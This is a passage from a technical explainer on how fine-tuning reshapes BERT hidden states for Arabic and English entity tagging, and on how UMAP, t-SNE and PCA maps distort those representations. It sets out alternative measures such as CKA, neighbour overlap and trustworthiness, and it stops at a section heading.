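where wₖ is the head's row of weights for tag k, pₖ is the probability the model gives to that tag, and the sum now covers all nine tags. Early in training, when the head's probabilities are similar for most tokens, all B-LOC tokens get nearly the same push, and B-PER tokens get a different one. Training changes shared weights and cannot move each token freely, but the overall tendency is to draw tokens with the same tag together and move different tags apart.

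This process leads towards neural collapse, which Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho reported in 2020 in image classifiers that they kept training after the models had stopped making mistakes on the training data. When all classes are the same size, the last-layer vectors of each class shrink towards the class mean, and the class means move to equal distances from one another. Measured from the overall mean, the cosine similarity between any two class means approaches −1/(C − 1) for C classes, or −0.125 for nine tags. The head's rows of weights line up with the same directions.

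A fine-tuned entity model is far from this limit. Younes trained only briefly, and most words have the tag O. When classes are very unequal, the theory predicts that the means of the rare classes move closer together and in extreme cases merge. Overlap between two rare tags can therefore come from their rarity, even if the words have little in common.

Medical text classifiers show a related pattern. In *Diagnosing Transformers*, Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned five BERT-sized models on four tasks using prostate cancer reports, each with two or three labels. These models use the vector of a special classification token to represent the whole report. In the last layer, the first two principal components of this vector explained 95% of the variance on average. Neural collapse would leave one dimension for two labels and two for three, so the finding is consistent with the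 theory, although Hsu and colleagues did not set out to test it.

High accuracy already implies much of what the before-and-after plots show. If a linear head tags most tokens correctly, most tokens must lie on the correct side of its flat boundaries. The plots can add details that the accuracy score does not contain, such as a tag that splits into several groups or errors concentrated in one place. Clear separation between tag colours adds little by itself, especially because UMAP tends to exaggerate the gaps between classes.

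UMAP plots add even less when they show training data. In one of Hsu and colleagues' tasks, the model PubMedBERT separated the classes on the training reports but mixed them on the test reports, and its accuracy on the rarest class was poor. A before-and-after comparison should therefore use text the model did not see during fine-tuning.

### How fine-tuning changes the full space

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, studied the same changes without a 2D map. They fine-tuned five sizes of BERT on English tasks, including part-of-speech tagging, classifying questions and identifying the meanings of prepositions. Their method, DirectProbe, divides the labelled vectors into clusters so that each cluster contains only one label and no two clusters have overlapping convex hulls. A cluster's convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that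 contains all its points. If there is exactly one cluster per label, a linear classifier can separate the labels.

In the smallest model, with two layers and 128 dimensions, part-of-speech tagging needed 3,936 clusters before fine-tuning and 20 afterwards. BERT-base needed only one cluster per label before fine-tuning on four of the five tasks. Its labels were already linearly separable, but fine-tuning increased the distance from each label to the nearest other label. Zhou and Srikumar note that neither the loss nor the optimiser explicitly requires this, because the head alone could have learned the task. But training adjusts all the weights, and the loss can be reduced both by enlarging the head weights and by moving the hidden states further apart.

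They then tested whether these distances matter for classifying a preposition's function, a task with 40 labels. They fine-tuned one copy of BERT-base on this task, one on the closely related task of classifying the preposition's role, and one on part-of-speech tagging, which gives all prepositions the same tag. For each copy, they measured the distances between the 40 function labels and trained a new classifier on the fixed hidden states.

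| Fine-tuning task | Labels that moved away from their nearest rival | Labels that moved closer | Average change in distance | Accuracy on preposition function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 87.75% |
| Preposition function | 40 | 0 | +5.29 | 89.58% |
| Preposition role | 27 | 13 | +1.02 | 88.53% |
| Part of speech | 0 | 40 | −1.68 | 83.24% |

The ranking by distance matches the ranking by accuracy, but with only four versions of one model, this does not prove that distance causes accuracy. Fine-tuning brought part-of-speech labels closer together when the new task did not require telling them apart. A map coloured by a property unrelated to the training task may therefore look more mixed after fine-tuning, even if training succeeded.

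Fine-tuning preserved the broad arrangement of the labels. Zhou and Srikumar measured the distances between all pairs of labels before and after fine-tuning, and the correlation between the two sets of distances stayed above 0.5 even in the upper layers of BERT-base. The lower layers changed much less, and their labels moved in similar directions. So if two separately fitted UMAP plots show the labels in completely different places, the fitting process is a likelier explanation than a complete reorganisation of the model.

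Fine-tuning also made the representations of the training and test sets less alike. For a four-layer BERT on part-of-speech tagging, the correlation between the label distances in the two sets fell from 0.96 to 0.72. On preposition function, it fell from 0.82 to 0.44. This was also the only case in the study where fine-tuning reduced accuracy, from 86.26% to 85.08%, but one case is too few to establish a link between the lower correlation and the lower accuracy. All of these results come from English BERT models, and DirectProbe ignores the structure inside each cluster.

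### Measures that need no map

The most direct measure is the cosine similarity between a token's hidden states in the two models. Younes calculated it for the first test sentence in each language and reported the 15 tokens that changed most. The similarities were close to 1 at the input, lower in the middle layer, and lowest in the last layer, where some Arabic tokens had values as low as 0.02. The English values were generally higher.

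The similarity of 0.02 is an extreme value from the most changed tokens of one sentence. It also does not show that the token's relations to other tokens changed. In 768 dimensions, randomly rotating all the vectors would give similarities around 0, typically within about 0.04, without changing any distance between tokens in the model. The difference between the languages is also uncertain, because fine-tuning may preserve a large component common to all tokens in one model, which would keep its cosine similarities high even when the rest of each vector changes. Subtracting each model's mean vector first would make the comparison fairer.

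Younes hypothesizes that the representations of words such as the Arabic for "King" changed more because these words occur often in the training data and under several tags, while the representation of a word meaning "and health-related" changed little because the word appears only in the test set. Absence from the training data cannot fully explain the small change, since the weights changed by fine-tuning apply to every word.

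In both languages, the weight matrices that compute queries, keys and values were highly similar before and after fine-tuning. The attention patterns they produced changed more, mainly in the upper layers, and the change affected more attention heads (the parallel attention computations within a layer) in English. Small changes to weights can add up over 12 layers, so nearly identical weights do not guarantee similar hidden states.

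Other measures compare relations within each model and are therefore unaffected by rotation. Neighbour overlap is the easiest to interpret. For each token, the researcher finds the k nearest neighbours in both full spaces and calculates the share that appears in both lists:

overlap(i) = |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

If 6 of a token's 10 neighbours are the same in both models, its overlap is 0.6. Two random lists of 10 from the 25,008 words of the ANERCorp test set would overlap by about 0.0004 on average. Embedding Comparator, a tool that Sevastjanova and colleagues describe, scores models in a similar way. A low overlap can mean only that fine-tuning reshuffled tokens within the same tag, so counting how many of the new neighbours have a different tag from the old ones also helps.

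Representational similarity analysis measures the distance between every pair of inputs in each model and correlates the two sets of distances. Hsu and colleagues applied it to 1,000 reports per task and found that the layers nearest the input barely changed during fine-tuning. Changes began in the middle layers and grew towards the output, as in Younes's token similarities.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing neural networks in 2019, gives one number for a whole layer. In its linear form, X and Y are the two tables of hidden states after centring each column:

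CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is 1 for a rotated copy and 0 when no column of one table correlates with any column of the other. The number of columns can differ, so CKA can also compare models of different sizes. Directions with high variance dominate CKA, so a single outlier dimension that survives fine-tuning can keep it near 1 while everything else changes. Thousands of O tokens can also hide changes among a few hundred entity words. Calculating CKA separately for entity tokens, with and without standardising, shows whether either problem is present.

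| Measure | Result for a rotated copy | Result if every vector shifts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of each token | Can fall to about 0 | Changes |
| Movement of a tag's mean | Changes | Changes |
| Neighbour overlap, Euclidean | 1 | 1 |
| Representational similarity, Euclidean | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 |

*Diagnosing Representation Dynamics in NER Model Extension* (Zhang, de La Chevasnerie and Fabre, 2025), a study of French entity recognition, shows that the movement of a tag's mean can reveal little. The researchers started with a model that recognised persons, locations and organisations in transcribed speech, and fine-tuned it to recognise phone numbers, email addresses, bank account numbers and customer identifiers as well. They compared differently trained versions of the fine-tuned model, but the same measurements can be used to compare a pretrained model with a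 fine-tuned one.

Three measures describe how each entity type's vectors changed. Mean drift is how far their centre moved. Variance change shows whether they spread out or drew together. Covariance drift is the average change in the Mahalanobis distance between pairs of tokens, which accounts for how the data vary in each direction. The table compares the original model with three others. The joint model learned all seven types together. The incremental model had further training on a smaller set rich in the new types. The partly frozen model had the same further training, but with the head's weights for the three old types held fixed.

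| Type | Compared model | Mean drift | Variance change | Covariance drift | Change in F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Joint | 3.52 | −1.48 | 0.22 | +1.7 |
| Person | Incremental | 2.96 | +6.85 | 0.46 | −8.2 |
| Person | Partly frozen | 2.01 | +3.06 | 0.36 | −0.9 |
| Location | Joint | 2.16 | −0.25 | 0.22 | −0.9 |
| Location | Incremental | 2.82 | +4.60 | 1.01 | −20.9 |
| Location | Partly frozen | 2.29 | −1.67 | 0.22 | −2.8 |
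| Organisation | Joint | 2.20 | −4.79 | 0.29 | +0.2 |
| Organisation | Incremental | 1.28 | −1.03 | 0.29 | −4.6 |
| Organisation | Partly frozen | 0.95 | −1.61 | 0.21 | −1.6 |

The centre of the person vectors moved furthest in the joint model, where F1 rose. The head was trained along with the hidden states, so it could adjust to the movement. Covariance drift fits the F1 results better than the centre's movement does. It was highest for locations in the incremental model, where F1 fell by 20.9 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to an overlap between locations and the new types, since addresses contain street numbers and postcodes that resemble phone numbers. When the head weights for the old types were held fixed, covariance drift for locations fell to 0.22 and most of the lost F1 returned.

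Even covariance drift is not a reliable substitute for testing the model. The drift for organisations was 0.29 in both the joint and the incremental model, but F1 was stable in one and fell by 4.6 points in the other. The study also used only one private data set. The explanation about street numbers remains a hypothesis until someone compares locations with and without numbers.

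## What a 2D map distorts

A 2D map distorts the distances between hidden states, whatever method produces it, because a plane has too few dimensions to preserve them all. At most three points in a plane can all be the same distance from one another, at the corners of an equilateral triangle. A fourth point needs a third dimension, and each additional point needs another, so nine equidistant points need eight dimensions.

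In the limit of neural collapse, the average hidden states of the model's nine tags are all equally far apart, which is possible in 768 dimensions but not in two. Even four points in a plane can get no closer to equal spacing than a square, whose diagonals are 41% longer than its sides. In a 3 × 3 grid of nine points, the closest points are 1 apart and opposite corners are 2.83 apart. Some tags must therefore look more closely related than others on a 2D map, even if the model keeps all nine equally distinct.

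PCA has the same problem. If nine tags have equal numbers of tokens and their averages are equidistant, those averages vary equally across the eight dimensions they span. Two axes show only a quarter of that variation, and small chance differences in the data determine which directions PCA selects.

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, found more than 2.5 million groups of three to eight mouse embryo cells whose gene activity measurements were all about equally far apart. The distances were small in some groups and large in others, but UMAP scattered both kinds across the map in the same way. On 2D maps of two data sets, the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance within such groups was 4 to 200 times higher than in the original data.

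Chari and Pachter also state that keeping every distance among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20% would require at least 1,842 dimensions, which overstates the difficulty. The standard formula behind such figures gives enough dimensions for any data set of that size, but a particular set may need fewer. For example, 10,000 hidden states from BERT-base fit exactly into 768 dimensions.

UMAP is designed only to keep neighbours close and other points further away. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) prove in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* that even this is impossible in two dimensions for nearly all large neighbour graphs. The number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of points.

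A 2D map can't always preserve which tokens are linked. Suppose a token is linked to six others, none of which are linked to each other. To show this correctly, the map must place all six within some distance r of the first token and more than r from one another. Any two of them then form an angle of more than 60° at the first token. Six such angles would add up to more than 360°, so a plane has room for at most five of these neighbors. Hub tokens of this kind can easily arise in UMAP's merged graph.

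The theorem is based on a count of all possible graphs. Most of these look nothing like the graph of a fine-tuned model's tokens, where tokens with the same tag tend to share neighbours. Snoeck and colleagues also studied graphs with built-in clusters. If the map is allowed to place some non-neighbours slightly closer than neighbours, their lower limit on the number of dimensions falls as the clusters become clearer. It then depends more on the number of clusters than on the number of points.

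### Distances between groups

The width of the gap between two groups on a UMAP plot means very little, because repulsion is so weak at long range. More generally, Lambert and colleagues write that t-SNE and UMAP treat all sufficiently dissimilar points as equally dissimilar.

*Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning* (Herrmann, Kazempour and colleagues, 2022) applied UMAP to 30,000 points on three nested hollow spheres. UMAP correctly separated the spheres into three groups, but the groups were no longer nested, and their relative positions changed from map to map.

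The same happens with real data. For each type of cell, Chari and Pachter ranked the other types from nearest to furthest, first in the full space and then on the map. The correlation between the two rankings was at most 0.4, and in some cases the order was partly reversed.

If the B-LOC group lies closer to B-ORG than to B-PER on a map of entity tags, that is not evidence that the model represents locations as more similar to organisations than to people. de Bodt and colleagues recommend removing the tick marks and numbers from the axes of these maps, because readers may use them to measure distances that have no meaning.

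### Size and density

UMAP gives each token its own unit of distance, so a compact group and a diffuse one can look equally dense. t-SNE also adjusts its scale to each point, with the same result. *t-viSNE* (2020), which describes a tool for checking t-SNE plots, shows three five-dimensional clusters with different spreads. A PCA plot shows the difference clearly, but t-SNE draws all three at roughly the same size.

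Younes's observation that the English tag groups are tighter than the Arabic ones depends on this kind of reading. The English test set also has almost twice as many words. If each map includes its whole test set, UMAP applies about half as much repulsion to each pair of English tokens, which could make the English groups look tighter even if the two models separated tags equally well. The English model's higher F1 makes Younes's interpretation plausible, but the maps add little support for it.

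One remedy is to keep the map and show the missing information as colour. *t-viSNE* colours each point by the density of its neighbourhood in the full space, which it derives from the scale that t-SNE assigned to the point. Another remedy is to use densMAP or UMATO, variants of UMAP that preserve density better.

### Gaps that the method creates

UMAP can show separate groups in data that have none. In *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, Irizarry (2024) drew 100 random points from a single normal distribution with three correlated variables. UMAP split them into separate groups, and each new random sample gave a different picture. This example shows that false groups can occur, but because UMAP is less reliable with so few points, it doesn't show how often they occur among thousands of tokens.

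Part of the cause is the neighbour graph, which can sharpen a weak division before UMAP draws anything. Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with six objects in two groups of three. Distances within the groups range from 0.5 to 0.75. Most distances between the groups are 1.1 or more, but one pair, referred to here as the bridge, is only 0.75 apart, as close as some members of the same group.

| n_neighbors | Weight of the bridge | Weights of other links between the groups |
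|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.19 to 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.58 | None |
| 2 | None | None |

At the lowest setting, the graph splits into two unconnected pieces, although the distances have not changed. The layout step then pushes the pieces apart. Herrmann and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want to help a clustering program find groups that really exist, but it can mislead someone trying to find out whether there are groups at all.

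UMAP distorts gradual variation most. Irizarry used it to map genetic data from Puerto Ricans, African Americans, and people from Britain, Spain and Nigeria. Both American populations have European and West African ancestry in varying proportions, and a PCA plot shows them spread out between the European and Nigerian groups. UMAP divided them into two clusters, one mostly Puerto Rican and the other mostly African American. Some members of each population appeared in the other's cluster, and a reader could mistake them for labeling errors.

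de Bodt and colleagues describe the same risk for a child whose parents come from different continents. The child may appear inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two. They also mapped 20,300 cells from brain tissue grown in the laboratory, sampled at ages from 0 to 120 days. Two methods designed for continuous data showed a path of development. UMAP, and t-SNE even more so, showed separate clusters instead.

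A language model may well represent some properties on a gradual scale, such as how much a word resembles a name. UMAP could split such a scale into two clusters and put each borderline word in one of them. On Younes's Arabic map, the words tagged O among the B-PER tokens could include such borderline words, but a researcher cannot tell from their position alone how close they are to the boundary.

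### The starting layout

Much of UMAP's reputed advantage over t-SNE in preserving the broad arrangement of data comes from the points' starting positions. *Statistical embedding* (2021) summarises experiments by Dmitry Kobak and George Linderman in which UMAP preserved the broad arrangement as poorly as t-SNE when both started from random positions. When t-SNE started from a PCA plot instead, it did as well as UMAP with a similarly informative start.

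A good map should unroll a Swiss roll, which is a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. *ActUp* (2023) reports that neither UMAP nor t-SNE could do this without a spectral start. Yang's explanation is that the spectral start is close to the best solution to a simplified version of UMAP's loss, so it already contains the broad arrangement, which the later link-by-link steps cannot create from random positions.

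The best initialization depends on the data. Kobak and Linderman recommended PCA for both t-SNE and UMAP. *Generalizable Spectral Embedding with an Application to UMAP* (2025) found that UMAP preserved the broad arrangement of some test shapes with spectral initialization but not with PCA. The paper also introduces a new method that relies on spectral embedding, and its examples favour that approach because they contain curved structures, which PCA cannot flatten. PCA initialization may work well for the last layer of a fine-tuned classifier, where a linear head has to separate the tags.

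Starting UMAP from a spectral layout can also introduce errors. *Selecting the independent coordinates of manifolds with large aspect ratios* (2019) used UMAP with a standard spectral start on a long, continuous strip, and some of the maps had knots while others had breaks. On such a strip, the first two eigenvectors can both describe position along the length and omit position across the width. According to the paper, running many more passes of the layout step can fix these errors.

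If every run uses the same spectral start, the groups will keep roughly the arrangement they began with, so repeating the map with new random seeds does not test for this problem. A better test is to draw one map from a spectral start, one from PCA and a few from random positions. If tokens with the same tag stay together but the groups' relative positions change, only the grouping is worth discussing.

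### Features that a map can hide

A map can also fail to show a difference that the model could easily use. Suppose the hidden states are random noise in all 768 coordinates, with a standard deviation of 1, and a feature raises one coordinate by 4 in half of the tokens. A classifier that uses only this coordinate, with a threshold halfway between the two groups' averages and so two standard deviations from each, will be right about 98% of the time.

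UMAP, however, works from distances across all the coordinates. Two tokens that both have the feature, or both lack it, have a typical squared distance of 2 × 768 = 1,536. If only one has it, the squared distance rises by 4² = 16, or about 1%. Random variation gives the squared distances a standard deviation of about 78, so many of a token's nearest neighbours will belong to the other group. The two groups can then overlap heavily on the map even though a linear classification head could separate them almost perfectly.

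PCA would find this feature, because its coordinate has a variance of 5 and the others have a variance of 1. It would probably miss a feature that only 1% of tokens have, which is roughly the share of words in the ANERCorp test set that begin a miscellaneous name. That feature's coordinate would have a variance of about 1.16, while some directions of pure noise reach about 1.4 by chance in a sample of 25,008 tokens.

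The feature is hidden because its effect on distance is small compared with chance variation, not because there are many dimensions. Herrmann and colleagues created three clusters in three dimensions and added 1,000 irrelevant features with random values between 0 and 1. A clustering program found the groups more accurately on a UMAP map than in the original data. The centres of the two closest clusters differ by 3 in each of the three useful dimensions, which adds 27 to the squared distance. The irrelevant features add about 167, but this varies by only about 6 from pair to pair. The signal is therefore more than four times the chance variation, compared with about a fifth in the 768-dimensional example.

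Fine-tuning usually increases the differences between tags in the model's last layer, so a 2D map is less likely to hide them. The map is more likely to hide properties that training did not reward. For example, if singular and plural tokens are thoroughly mixed on a map of a model fine-tuned to tag entities, the hidden states may still encode the distinction.

### What t-SNE can get wrong, and what UMAP shares

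The strongest mathematical results about misleading clusters concern t-SNE. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2026), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that a map with perfectly separated clusters can come from data with almost no separation. They measure separation with the silhouette score. If a is a point's average distance to its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group, the score is:

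(b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means clear separation and a score near 0 means hardly any.

The proof relies on the way t-SNE turns distances into probabilities. The probability that point i picks point j as a neighbour is:

exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

If every squared distance grows by a constant C, each exponential is multiplied by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σᵢ²). The factor cancels, so the probabilities and the maps t-SNE can produce stay the same.

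If all squared distances are 1 within two groups and 9 between them, the distances are 1 and 3, and the silhouette score is (3 − 1) / 3 = 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance makes the distances 10.05 and 10.44, and the score falls to 0.04. t-SNE treats the two data sets identically. Bergam and colleagues also built a similarly altered version of a real set of 2,638 blood cells, and its map was nearly indistinguishable from the original's.

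Whether the clusters on the second map are false depends on what counts as a cluster. Distance separates the impostor's clusters only very weakly, but each point has the same nearest neighbours, in the same order, as in the original. High-dimensional noise has almost the same effect as adding a constant to every squared distance. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 768 coordinates adds about 1,536 and can push the silhouette score of real groups close to 0. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that t-SNE may be better at filtering out noise because such a constant does not affect its output. Their theorem shows that a clean gap on the map does not indicate how wide the gap is in the full space, but it does not show that the groups are imaginary.

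They also proved that any two maps t-SNE can produce from the same number of points can come from two data sets with almost identical distances. In their demonstration, 200 points were all nearly the same distance apart, and changes of at most 1% produced very different maps, some with clear groups. They designed these changes to produce particular maps, and ordinary measurement error is unlikely to have the same effect.

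**Hidden clusters.** t-SNE can also hide groups. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points in 2,000 dimensions that formed two groups, which t-SNE displayed correctly. When they added a single point at the mean of all the data, the two groups disappeared from the map. In so many dimensions, the added point is nearly every other point's nearest neighbour, which draws the groups together. With unit noise, its squared distance to an ordinary point is about 2,000, compared with about 4,000 between two ordinary points.

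Adding specially placed points to a dataset can hide real groups on a t-SNE map, but the proof covers only a perplexity of 1, which nobody would use in practice. For normal settings the evidence is experimental. One experiment used 2,225 BBC news articles, which a relative of BERT had turned into vectors of 1,024 numbers. Adding 220 such points halved the silhouette score of the five news topics on the map.

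Groups can also disappear without any added points. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) presents real data sets with clear clusters that t-SNE does not show, even after tuning. Plots with a lower t-SNE loss sometimes showed the clusters less clearly.

**Outliers.** t-SNE cannot show how extreme an outlier is. Bergam and colleagues measure this by dividing the gap between the outlier and the rest of the data by the width of the rest. On a t-SNE map of many points, this ratio cannot be much above 3.3, however large it is in the data, and in practice it was rarely above 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the ordinary transactions, while PCA mostly kept them apart. This is another reason to check a PCA plot of the hidden states for tokens with extreme values.

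Bergam and colleagues did not prove any results about UMAP, but they repeated some of their experiments with it. The impostor blood cells again gave a map with much the same clusters, although the clusters' positions changed. UMAP was also highly unstable for the 200 nearly equidistant points. Adding a single point disrupted the map much less than with t-SNE, but adding several could change the shapes of clusters considerably.

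UMAP's formula suggests a reason for the first result. UMAP subtracts ρ, the distance to the nearest neighbour, from each distance, so adding a constant to all distances leaves the weights unchanged. In t-SNE, the constant must be added to squared distances instead, which fits the finding that the impostor's UMAP map was similar but not identical. The width of a gap on a UMAP map is therefore no better guide to the strength of a cluster than it is on a t-SNE map. The theorem about outliers depends on t-SNE's loss, so the same limit may not apply to UMAP.

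### Which questions suit a UMAP map

In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers that used dimension reduction to explore data visually. They sorted the papers' uses of the plots into seven tasks and judged from earlier experiments which methods suit each task. The table applies these tasks to a map of entity tags.

| Task | Example | Suits UMAP? |
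|---|---|---|
| Finding neighbours | Which tokens are most similar to "Kat"? | Yes |
| Finding outliers | Which tokens belong to no group? | Yes |
| Finding clusters | Do the tokens form groups? | Yes |
| Judging distances between points | How different are these two tokens? | No |
| Judging the separability of classes | How distinct are B-LOC and B-ORG? | No |
| Judging distances between clusters | Is B-LOC closer to B-ORG or to B-PER? | No |
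| Judging the density of clusters | Are B-PER tokens more alike than B-MISC tokens? | No |

PCA and multidimensional scaling suit the last four tasks better. Of these, class separability matters most here, since researchers often use these plots to explain how a trained classifier tells its classes apart. Jeon and colleagues accept that UMAP and t-SNE can show how far classes are mixed. However, both methods exaggerate the distance between classes. A map can therefore suggest that some B-ORG tokens lie among the B-LOC tokens, but it cannot show how well the model separates the rest.

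Misuse here means using a method for a task that depends on structure the method does not aim to preserve. A paper fully misuses dimension reduction if none of its methods suits the task, and partially misuses it if only some do. t-SNE appeared in 75 of the 136 papers reviewed and accounted for the most misuse. UMAP appeared in 31 and had the highest rate of misuse among the four main methods. More than 40% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method.

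This definition concerns only whether the method suits the task, so a paper can misuse UMAP and still be right about its data, or use it for a suitable task and still be wrong. For example, UMAP is good at displaying clusters that exist, but as Irizarry's 100 random points show, it can also display clusters that do not exist. The ratings also do not account for settings such as n_neighbors, because nearly all the papers failed to report them. Where a paper did not state its task, the reviewers inferred it from the examples.

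The rating for outliers seems to conflict with the results of Bergam and colleagues, partly because "outlier" means different things in the two studies. Jeon and colleagues cite a user study, *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* (2021), in which people identified the clusters in a plot and the points that belonged to them. Deciding whether a point belongs to a group is easier than judging how extreme it is. But the fraud example shows that t-SNE can fail even at the easier task, so an empty margin around the groups on a map does not rule out outliers.

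*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers often interpret the distances between clusters in dimensionality reduction plots despite repeated advice against it. Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 people who regularly use such plots, and three said they chose UMAP because reviewers might object to a less familiar method.

### The dispute over single-cell maps

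Biologists have argued about these maps more than anyone else, because they use them to display the gene activity of thousands of cells. Chari and Pachter call the maps specious and consider them counterproductive even for exploring data. In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reply that the maps preserve useful information about groups of cells.

Chari and Pachter trained a neural network to arrange cells in any chosen shape, including the elephant in the title, while preserving some of the distances between them. They compared its output with UMAP and t-SNE by measuring how closely the distances between cell types, and the spread within each type, matched the full data. The elephant scored about as well as the standard maps, or better, so they concluded that the shapes on a UMAP map are arbitrary.

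Lause and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same three data sets and confirmed the scores. They then added measures that do not depend on preserving distances:

| Measure | UMAP and t-SNE | 2D PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Cells whose type the 10 nearest neighbours on the map predict correctly | Over 90% | Under 62% |
| Share of the 10 original nearest neighbours that remain neighbours on the map | Over 15%, but under 40% | Under 5% |

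UMAP and t-SNE also had silhouette scores at least 0.3 higher. Earlier researchers had derived the cell types by clustering the same measurements, which could favour methods that display clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the test on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

This answers the elephant argument, because a map that keeps cells of the same type together is not arbitrary, and the elephant does this much less well. But the reply doesn't address the rest of the original criticism.

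The two sides largely agree that the map loses most of a cell's nearest neighbours. Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with those in the full data. The average Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct cells across both lists, was above 0.7, equivalent to fewer than 14 shared neighbours out of 30. The figures from Lause and colleagues also mean that a cell loses most of its ten nearest neighbours. Its new neighbours usually come from the same region of the full space and have the same type, so the map is more reliable for groups than for individual cells.

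Two studies disagree on whether cell types are harder to predict from two-dimensional data. Chari and Pachter, using 50 neighbours, found that predictions were consistently worse in two dimensions than in more. Lause and colleagues, using ten, found that they were as good as in the full data, or better. The number of neighbours may not explain the difference, because the studies also used partly different data.

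Silhouette scores were much higher on the UMAP and t-SNE maps than in the full data. Lause and colleagues take this as a sign that distances in thousands of dimensions are uninformative and may not be worth preserving. The results of Bergam and colleagues support a more cautious reading, because t-SNE can produce a high score whether the original separation is strong or weak. The groups are easier to see on the map, but the higher score does not measure how distinct they are in the full data.

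Entity tags come from annotators rather than from clustering, which removes one source of bias. But a score of 90% would be far less impressive than it is for cells, because always predicting O would be right for 86.5% of the words in the ANERCorp test set. A researcher would therefore need to calculate the score separately for each tag.

Both sides agree that the maps distort distances and that nobody should use the 2D coordinates for further calculations. They disagree mainly about whether the maps are useful for exploration. Chari and Pachter argue that a researcher cannot know which features of a map to trust without first doing the analysis the map was meant to guide. Lause and colleagues recommend using maps to form hypotheses and then testing them on the full data. Irizarry also considers UMAP useful for exploration, but advises against presenting the plots as results in papers, where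 readers may not know how the method works.

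## Checking a cluster against the original vectors

The hidden states are still available after UMAP has plotted them, so a researcher can test an apparent cluster in the full space. The first step is to circle the group on the map and save its row numbers, because the researcher might otherwise select slightly different points on each new plot. It makes sense to start with tests that take minutes and run the slower ones only on groups that pass.

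### Repeating the map

Combining five random seeds, three values of n_neighbors (10, 30 and 100) and three starting layouts (spectral, PCA and random) gives 45 maps. Computing them for the ANERCorp test set should take less than an hour on a laptop. A script can then check whether the saved group stays together by finding the 15 points nearest each of its tokens on every map and counting how many belong to the group. A group of 60 tokens that averages 13 out of 15 on nearly all the maps is stable. If the average drops to 4 on every map with a random starting layout, the group depended on the starting layout.

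van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, give an example of what a single map can do. They ran UMAP twice, with the same default settings, on 19,029 nerve-fibre paths from a brain scan, sorted into eight classes. On one map a class appeared in two pieces with another class between them. On the other map it was whole.

Stability across runs does not prove that a cluster is meaningful. Changing the seed leaves the neighbour graph almost unchanged, so a false gap in the graph can reappear on every map. Changing n_neighbors alters the graph but not the vectors, the distance measure or the sample, so an island caused by an outlier dimension can appear in all 45 runs. A PCA plot does not depend on the graph, but it uses the same vectors. Repeating the analysis on a random half of the sentences tests whether the cluster depends on a few articles. A cluster that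 passes all these checks is not an accident of the layout, but it may still be an artefact of the data or the distance measure.

### Trustworthiness and continuity

The next test measures how well one map preserves neighbours. Samuel Kaski, Jarkko Venna and colleagues proposed two scores for this in 2003. Trustworthiness falls when a map shows false neighbours, and continuity falls when it separates true ones. For n tokens and k neighbours, trustworthiness is:

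T = 1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i, j) − k)

The inner sum covers the tokens j that are among the k nearest to i on the map but not in the full space, and r(i, j) is the rank of j among i's neighbours in the full space. Continuity uses the same formula with the two spaces exchanged, so it covers the true neighbours that are missing on the map and measures how far down they rank there. The factor in front keeps both scores between 0 and 1 if k is less than half of n.

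An example with k = 1 needs only four tokens on a line, A, B, C and D. Token D is far from the others in the original space, but the map places it between B and C.

| Token | Full position | Map position | True nearest | Nearest on map | Trustworthiness penalty | Continuity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | B | B | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | A | D | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | B | D | 2 | 1 |
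| D | 7 | 1.6 | C | B | 1 | 1 |

D is B's nearest point on the map but its third nearest in the full space, so the penalty is 3 − 1 = 2. The trustworthiness penalties add up to 5 and the continuity penalties to 3. With n = 4 and k = 1 the scaling factor is 1/8, so trustworthiness is 1 − 5/8 = 0.375 and continuity is 1 − 3/8 = 0.625. Trustworthiness is lower because placing an outlier inside a group creates false neighbours that rank low in the full space, while the true neighbours drop only one place on the map.

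High trustworthiness scores need careful reading because a map with random positions scores about 0.5, not 0, and the penalties are relative to the size of the data set. With 25,008 tokens and k = 15, a score of 0.95 means that the average penalty per neighbour is about 1,250 ranks. A score for the whole map can also hide a bad region, so it is better to compute the penalty for each token and colour the map by it. If the saved group has much larger penalties than the rest of the map, its members are probably close together on the map but not in the original vectors.

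### Separating graph errors from layout errors

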